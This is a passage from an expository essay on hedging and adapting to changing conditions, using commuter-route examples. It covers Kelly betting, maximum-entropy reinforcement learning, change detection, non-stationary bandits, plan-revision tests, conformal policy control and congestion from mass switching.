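Gamblers who reinvest their winnings face the same arithmetic. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who repeatedly bets at even odds with a better than even chance of winning. If that chance is 60%, betting everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, about six times the original stake after ten bets, but only a 0.6% chance of not being broke by then. Kelly's rule is to bet a share of current wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Here that is 20%, and wealth grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. If there are several possible outcomes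 and the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide all the money among them in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds.

Kelly also explains when the rule doesn't apply. A gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest the winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Commuting is like this, because an hour lost on Monday doesn't make Tuesday's trip any longer.

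Savings do compound, but dividing savers between two funds doesn't protect any of them. If one fund collapses, its savers are still ruined. A planner should instead divide each saver's money between the funds. The analogy with seeds is closer for a farming region that plants seed saved from its last harvest, because a total failure would leave nothing to sow. Even there, the long-run growth rate isn't enough to guide the planner, because *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* finds that the variability of growth also has a large effect on a population's chance of survival.

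### Rewarding a policy for randomness

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Ordinary training tends to settle on a single way of doing a task. Maximum-entropy training instead maximizes

expected reward + *α* × entropy,

where entropy measures how random the policy's actions are, and *α* sets how much that randomness is worth.

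Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary policy always used the same path and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many paths, and some of them still worked. In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers moved the hole in whatever direction did the most harm. Both policies nearly always succeeded after small moves. Only the maximum-entropy policy still worked when the hole moved 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and neither worked after larger moves.

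They also proved that the maximum-entropy objective equals the worst expected reward over a set of similar reward functions. An adversary who knows the policy can take more reward away from the actions it uses most, so a policy that spreads its choices across actions loses less. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who targets the option most users choose.

For the three routes, this objective gives each route a share proportional to exp(−time/*α*).

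| Weight on randomness, *α* | Shares of the 30-, 32- and 35-minute routes | Average on an ordinary day | Average after the worst cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 69%, 25%, 6% | 30.8 | 72.2 |
| 5 | 49%, 33%, 18% | 31.6 | 61.0 |
| 20 | 37%, 34%, 29% | 32.1 | 54.5 |

The protection is weak unless *α* is fairly large, and Eysenbach and Levine found the same in their experiments. Bad options get few users, which is an advantage over an equal split. With *α* = 5, a fourth route that took 60 minutes would get about 0.1% of users.

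The guarantee covers only changes that keep conditions close enough to those in training, by a particular mathematical measure. To protect against changes in how the world responds to actions, and not just in rewards, the theory requires training on a more pessimistic reward, which can be hard to calculate. Eysenbach and Levine don't claim that the method is the best way to make a policy robust.

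Adding random noise to an ordinary policy isn't a substitute for a maximum-entropy policy. In a navigation task with penalized areas near the start, the maximum-entropy policy moved predictably past them and varied its path only later. An ordinary policy with enough noise to get around a new obstacle also strayed into the penalized areas. A planner should likewise vary its recommendations where several options are good, but not where only one is safe.

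### Who gets the slower route?

An equal split makes a third of the users take the 35-minute route. At two trips a day over 220 working days, they lose almost 37 hours a year compared with the fastest route. If cuts fall at random, they get nothing in return.

Splitting users across routes can leave some of them worse off even when the group as a whole gains. Suppose an attacker strikes the busiest route on 10% of days, and picks one at random when the routes are equally busy. If the planner sends everyone down the fastest route, the average trip takes 36 minutes. If it splits users equally among three routes, their trips average 32, 34 and 37 minutes, depending on the route. The overall average falls to 34.3 minutes, but trips on the slowest route take a minute longer than if everyone had been sent down the fastest one.

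The planner can fix this by rotating users among the routes, so that everyone averages 34.3 minutes. Rotation works for daily trips but not for choices that people make once, such as where to buy a house. For those, the planner can only give everyone the same chance of each option.

Manski distinguishes treating people equally beforehand, as a lottery does, from giving them the same result. Democratic societies usually want people in the same position to get the same result, as with income tax, though they accept lotteries for jury service and tax audits. Manski (2025) returns to whether society might prefer equal treatment as a matter of principle in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*. Medical ethics allows doctors to assign treatments at random only when nobody can say which is better. By that standard, uncertainty about the future doesn't by itself justify a planner sending some people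 down a road it knows to be slower.

Users may also not know that the planner is splitting them across routes. Someone who asks for the fastest route and gets the 35-minute one, with no explanation, has good reason to feel deceived. The planner could tell them how much slower the route is and why it recommends it, but they might then switch to the fastest one. Whether they would gain from that depends on what causes the cuts. If accidents hit all the routes equally often, the fastest route is still better for each user, so people may stop following the split. When the attacker cuts the three routes 37%, 34% and 29% of the time, all three average 52.3 minutes, so nobody gains by switching.

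These problems are smaller when the options are nearly equal. If two roads take 30 minutes and 30 minutes 6 seconds, dividing users evenly adds three seconds to the average trip. The planner could also show both and let people choose. It would do even better to account for differences between users, which Manski notes is often uncontroversial. People who can work from home when the tunnel closes could take the tunnel, while those with fixed shifts take the surface road.

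### Three routes over one bridge

Splitting users across options protects them only if the options fail separately. If all three routes cross the same bridge, closing it adds an hour to every trip. The average trip then takes 92.3 minutes with an equal split, compared with 90 if everyone had taken the fastest route, so the split adds 2.3 minutes and provides no protection. Similarly, in Kohli's simulations, spreading clients over ten AI providers did not reduce the market falls when the clients kept the same selling rules.

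The best division changes if only some of the routes share the bridge. Suppose the 30- and 32-minute routes both cross it and the 35-minute route doesn't. If the planner splits users equally among the three routes, two-thirds of them cross the bridge, and the worst case is 72.3 minutes. Putting half on the 30-minute route and half on the 35-minute one lowers the worst case to 62.5 minutes, although it uses fewer routes. The planner therefore needs information about what each option depends on before it can divide its users, and past travel times don't show that two routes share a bridge that has never closed.

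## Can a planner wait for the change and then switch?

A planner that can switch quickly and with little loss may not need to hedge. In the earlier example with two regimes, the tunnel closes on 1% of days until a lasting change, after 1,000 days on average, raises that to 50%. A commuter who hedges by always taking the surface road loses 9.4 minutes a day, or 9,400 minutes before the change comes. One who keeps taking the tunnel until it closes two days in a row loses 20 minutes a day after the change, but only for about six days, or 120 minutes in total. Hedging therefore loses almost 80 times as much time as waiting.

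Waiting works here because the commuter can see a closure, loses little on each bad day and can change roads the next morning. If the bad regime instead began with an accident that injured the commuter, hedging would be the better plan once the injury was as bad as losing about 155 hours, so a week in hospital would be enough. Switching after the change cannot prevent a loss that comes all at once. Savers who left the peso the day after the 1976 devaluation had already suffered the 46% fall.

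Some choices are also hard to reverse. After the Gotthard derailment, SBB moved its trains to the mountain route within an hour, but people who had bought homes because of the fast timetable couldn't move as easily. Suppose a change adds 20 minutes to each of a commuter's 440 trips a year, and moving house is as bad as losing 300 hours. Moving saves 147 hours a year, so it takes about two years to make up for the move. The Gotthard tunnel fully reopened after less than thirteen months, so someone who moved at once would have lost more than they gained. A planner can reduce this problem by suggesting that newcomers rent for a year. This is also a hedge, because keeping a choice open usually means giving something up.

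### False alarms and delay

A commuter who waits for two closures in a row is using a simple change detector. Requiring more closures makes false alarms rarer but delays the switch.

| Closures in a row before switching | Average time to a false alarm in the good regime | Average time to notice the bad regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 2 days |
| 2 | 10,100 days | 6 days |
| 3 | about 1 million days | 14 days |

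Waiting for a third closure means losing another 160 minutes to avoid a false alarm that happens about once in 28 years. That isn't worthwhile for someone who can return to the tunnel the following week, but it could be for someone who would have to sell a house.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe a better detector called CuSum, which adds up evidence instead of requiring an unbroken run. Each day's score is

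ln(probability of the day's result in the bad regime / its probability in the good regime).

Each closure adds ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.9 to the running total, and each open day subtracts 0.7, though the total never falls below zero. If the alarm goes off when the total passes ln *γ*, false alarms are at least *γ* days apart on average. With *γ* = 1,000, the threshold is 6.9, so two closures with one open day between them are enough to trigger the alarm. For the tunnel, this rule detects the change after about 4.5 days and gives a false alarm about every 4,900 days.

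When false alarms must be very rare, no detector can have an average delay much shorter than

ln *γ* / *I*,

where *I* is the average daily rise in the score after the change, here 1.6. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies this limit to false statements by language models, explains that each observation supplies a certain amount of evidence and the detector must collect enough before it stops. Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only about three days to this limit, while the rule based on unbroken runs needs eight more.

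Small changes take longer to notice but do less harm in the meantime. With false alarms 10,000 days apart, the limit is about 6 days if the closure rate jumps to 50%, and about 21 days if it jumps to 20%. But at 20% the tunnel is only 2 minutes slower than the surface road, so the commuter loses 43 minutes, compared with 114 at 50%. A rise from 1% to 2% would take more than six years to notice, but the tunnel would still be the right choice. These figures assume a detector designed for the correct new closure rate, which, as Halme and Koivunen point out, is usually unknown.

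Practical detectors vary widely. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports tests in which one detector caught 30% of the smallest shifts, after an average of 7 days, and 90% of the largest, after 2 days. Another caught no shifts of any size. Detectors that depend on outcomes also have to wait for them. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an outcome-based monitor for a mental-health model. When outcomes arrived a month late, the monitor raised no alarm during the simulation, which lasted only slightly longer than the delay.

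### Roads that nobody drives

A planner that sends everyone through the tunnel will detect when the tunnel gets worse, but it may not detect when the surface road gets better. If the city rebuilds the surface road so that the trip takes 25 minutes, the tunnel's data don't change, and the planner keeps recommending the tunnel.

Efficient learning algorithms have this weakness because they soon stop trying options that look inferior. For example, the KL-UCB app sends only one or two more trips down the slower road in a run of 20,000 trips than in a run of 10,000. Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that if an algorithm's regret over *T* trips grows only as fast as log *T* in a stable world, it can grow at least as fast as *T* / log *T* when conditions change abruptly. That is almost in proportion to the number of trips.

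Adding a change detector isn't enough, because it needs data from options the planner rarely chooses. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) explains that a good detector needs about log *T* results from an option, but a standard algorithm would take about *T* trips to collect that many from an option it considers inferior. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a detector and forced exploration, which tries a selected set of options at regular intervals. When the detector finds a change, the algorithm restarts from scratch. In the paper's experiments, this combination beat existing methods in nine kinds of bandit problem.

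Forced exploration takes little time from the average user when a planner has many users. If 10 of the 1,000 commuters take the surface road each day, they lose a total of 94 minutes, or about 6 seconds per commuter when averaged over all 1,000. The planner then gets ten travel times a day for the surface road and would notice almost immediately that it had been rebuilt. A single commuter who tried the surface road on a random 1% of days would take 100 days on average to find out.

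The planner doesn't need these trips if it can observe the alternatives another way. Fund returns and most road closures, for example, are public. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) also cites a proposal to drop forced exploration when all the options change at the same time, since a change in the favorite then reveals that the others have changed too.

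### Options whose values keep drifting

Conditions may also change a little at a time, so that there is no single moment to detect. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how much this costs a planner that sees only the results of the options it picks. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and regret is the shortfall from always choosing whichever option is best at the time. Let *V* be the total amount of change over *T* choices, counting at each step only the option whose average reward changes most. With *K* options, the lowest regret that any planner can guarantee is, apart from a factor that depends weakly on *K*, of order

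(*KV*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3).

For simplicity, we leave out *K*. Suppose conditions stay fixed for blocks of Δ choices, and in each block one randomly chosen option is better than the rest by about 1/√Δ. That difference is too small to identify reliably in Δ tries, so the planner loses about Δ × 1/√Δ = √Δ per block, or *T*/√Δ over all *T*/Δ blocks. Shorter blocks increase this loss, but they also increase the total change, because rewards change by about 1/√Δ with each new block. The total change is about *T*/Δ^(3/2), which can't exceed *V*, so blocks must be at least about (*T*/*V*)^(2/3) choices long. At that length, the loss is about *V*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3).

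If *V* is fixed, making ten times as many choices multiplies this regret by only 4.6, so the average loss per choice falls by about half. But if *V* grows in proportion to *T*, the average loss never shrinks.

Old data reduce noise but may no longer be accurate. Besbes and colleagues balance this benefit against the risk by having the planner discard everything it has learned at fixed intervals. With two options and 10,000 choices, it should start afresh every 518 choices if *V* is 1, and every 112 if *V* is 10. The planner needs to know *V* in advance, which is a serious drawback when it doesn't know what kind of future to expect.

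### Keeping some weight on the losers

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied a planner that can see how every option performed, including those it didn't use. Their fixed-share method gives each option a weight and lowers the weights of options that do badly. It then redistributes a small part of the total, so that no option's weight ever gets close to zero. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, analyze, the second step is

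new weight = *α*/*d* + (1 − *α*) × updated weight,

where *d* is the number of options and *α* is the share that the method redistributes.

Suppose a planner divides commuters between the tunnel and the surface road in proportion to their weights, and every 10 minutes that one road saves over the other doubles its relative weight. Each open day halves the surface road's weight relative to the tunnel's, and each closure multiplies it by 32. Without sharing, 100 open days reduce the surface road's relative weight to 1/2^100, and the planner needs 20 closures in a row before the two weights are equal again.

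With *α* = 0.02, each road keeps at least 1% of the weight, and the surface road's share settles at about 2%. That share rises to 39% after one closure and to 95% after a second. In ordinary times, this setting adds 0.2 minutes a day to the average commuter's travel time. The planner also overreacts to isolated closures. It moves more than a third of its users after a single one, although most return within a few days.

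Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound shows how well this works in general. Suppose a planner chooses between two roads for 10,000 days, with trips taking between 30 and 90 minutes. With the right settings, its average trip is at most 2.6 minutes longer than that of a planner who knew the best three days on which to switch. The bound holds even if the changes follow no pattern. With ten roads instead of two, it rises by only about 8%, so tracking many alternatives adds little to the bound if their results are visible. A pension planner can meet that condition more easily than a navigation app because it can look up every fund's return.

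### Is the present choice still the best?

A detector can go off when no switch is needed. Snow that delays both of the commuter's routes equally, for example, changes travel times but not the best choice. A change may also be an improvement, and *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) acknowledges that its monitor can go off because a model's probability estimates have become more accurate. The monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) responds only when losses rise too far. It would still go off in the snow, and it would miss the rebuilding of the surface road, because the tunnel's users lose no more time than before.

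*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) proposes restarting a learning algorithm only when every option has at some point fallen well behind the best one. The algorithm can then avoid restarting when a change leaves the best option in place or displaces it only briefly. It retries rejected options on a random schedule and matches Besbes and colleagues' bound, up to logarithmic factors, without needing *V* as an input.

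Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, apply a similar idea to plans that organizations rarely revise. Their test, RADAR, estimates how much worse the present plan is than the best plan for current conditions. This is difficult when nobody has written down how the organization weighs its goals, such as short response times against even workloads. The test has three steps:

1. Infer those weights from the old plan, by finding the ones under which it was the best choice for the old data.
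2. Use half of the new data to find the best plan under the same weights.
3. Compare the two plans on the other half, and recommend a revision only if the old plan is worse by more than a set tolerance.

Splitting the data keeps the optimizer's curse from making the new plan look too good.

Zheng and colleagues tested RADAR on an invented shop that divides its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, using pictures of products to represent demand. In one case, the pictures changed but each category's share of demand did not, so the old division was still the best. In another, the best division changed but the cost of the old one hardly changed. The table shows how often each test recommended a revision in 50 trials, after the largest changes Zheng and colleagues report.

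| Test | Old division still best | Old division no longer best |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Any change in the data | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the cost of the old division | 6% | 4% |

The test for any change in the data was about as good as RADAR at detecting the harmful case, but it also gave a false alarm every time in the harmless case. RADAR was much worse at detecting smaller changes, and caught only 14% of the smallest harmful ones in the table.

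They also applied RADAR to the Atlanta police, who group 78 patrol areas into six zones. The department kept the same zone plan from December 2011 to March 2019. A conventional change detector raised an alarm at every check, while RADAR raised its first in June 2016. Workload differences between zones grew by 18% in 2017. The plan the department eventually adopted reduced the imbalance by 43% and response times for urgent calls by 5.8%, so a better plan existed by then.

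The evidence comes from one city, studied after the fact, so it doesn't show how often RADAR would warn too early or too late elsewhere. The method also assumes that the old plan was the best one when the department adopted it, and that Zheng and colleagues listed the right goals. If several sets of weights fit the old plan equally well, they may lead to opposite conclusions, and more data from the new regime can't show which is correct.

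### How far to move from a trusted policy

Once a planner decides to switch, it has to judge how far to go. It may have good data on the outcomes of its current recommendations but very little on the outcomes of the new ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from a policy already known to be safe and moves toward a more ambitious one only as far as the data support.

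Suppose a planner sends 10% of drivers over a mountain road and 90% along the surface road, and wants to reverse those shares because the mountain road is faster. Drivers get stuck on 10% of mountain trips and 1% of surface trips, and the planner will accept an overall rate of 4%. The present policy's rate is 1.9%, while the new one's would be 9.1%. The method gives each road a weight equal to the smaller of

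its share under the new policy, and *β* × its share under the old one,

and then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Raising *β* from 1/9 to 9 moves the mountain road's share from 10% to 90%. The planner raises *β* step by step and uses its old trips to estimate the risk at each step. If a third of drivers were to take the mountain road, for instance, each past mountain trip would count 3.3 times and each surface trip 0.74 times. The estimated risk is then exactly 4%, so the planner stops at *β* = 0.5. In practice it would stop slightly earlier, because the method adds a safety margin for the limited amount of data.

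The optimizer's curse would affect the simpler approach of estimating the risk of many policies and choosing the most ambitious one that looks safe. Prinster and colleagues prove that their procedure keeps the average risk at or below the chosen limit plus an allowance, which is small if no single past observation has much influence on *β*.

In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences for a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80% of the proposals were soon unusable. Moderate limits on that share led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

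The method controls the risk from the planner's own change of policy, but it assumes that the world stays the same. If drivers began to get stuck on half of mountain trips, the overall rate would rise to about 17%, far above the limit. A full switch would have raised it to 45%, so a partial switch still reduces the harm. The planner also needs some data on every option, since it can't reweight trips that nobody has made.

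### When everyone switches at once

Reweighting old trips also can't show what happens when many more people use the same road. Suppose again that each driver beyond the first 500 adds 0.06 minutes to everyone's 40-minute trip on the surface road. The tunnel now closes without warning on half of all days, so its average trip takes 60 minutes.

| Commuters moved to the surface road | Surface road | Tunnel | Average for everyone |
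|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 500 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 833 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 70 | nobody uses it | 70 |

The planner was right that the regime had changed and the surface road was faster, but moving everyone there makes the average trip 10 minutes longer than doing nothing. The switch suddenly adds traffic to the surface road, which also slows anyone who already used it. If commuters choose for themselves, they keep switching until both roads take 60 minutes, and nobody gains from the change.

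The planner can make things worse by reacting to each new result. When the surface road takes 70 minutes and the tunnel 60, it sends everyone back to the tunnel. The surface road is then empty and takes 40 minutes, so the planner moves everyone there again. If it alternates every day, the average trip takes 65 minutes, and a change detector on either road keeps detecting large changes that the planner itself caused.

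Moving people in stages avoids this. If the planner moves 100 commuters a day and watches the surface road's travel time, it reaches the best division on the fifth day. Compared with moving 500 at once, this delay adds a total of 20 minutes to the average commuter's travel time, the same amount the mass switch adds every day. The 20 or so commuters who used the surface road under the fixed-share rule can't replace this trial, because their trips show only how fast the road is when it is nearly empty.

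A gradual switch is harder to justify when those who leave last lose the most. If a fund is failing, savers who sell early get a better price, and their sales lower the price for the rest. Staggering the sales can reduce the total loss, as it did for the agents in Kohli's simulations. But the planner has to decide who sells first, and savers, unlike commuters, can't take turns going first.
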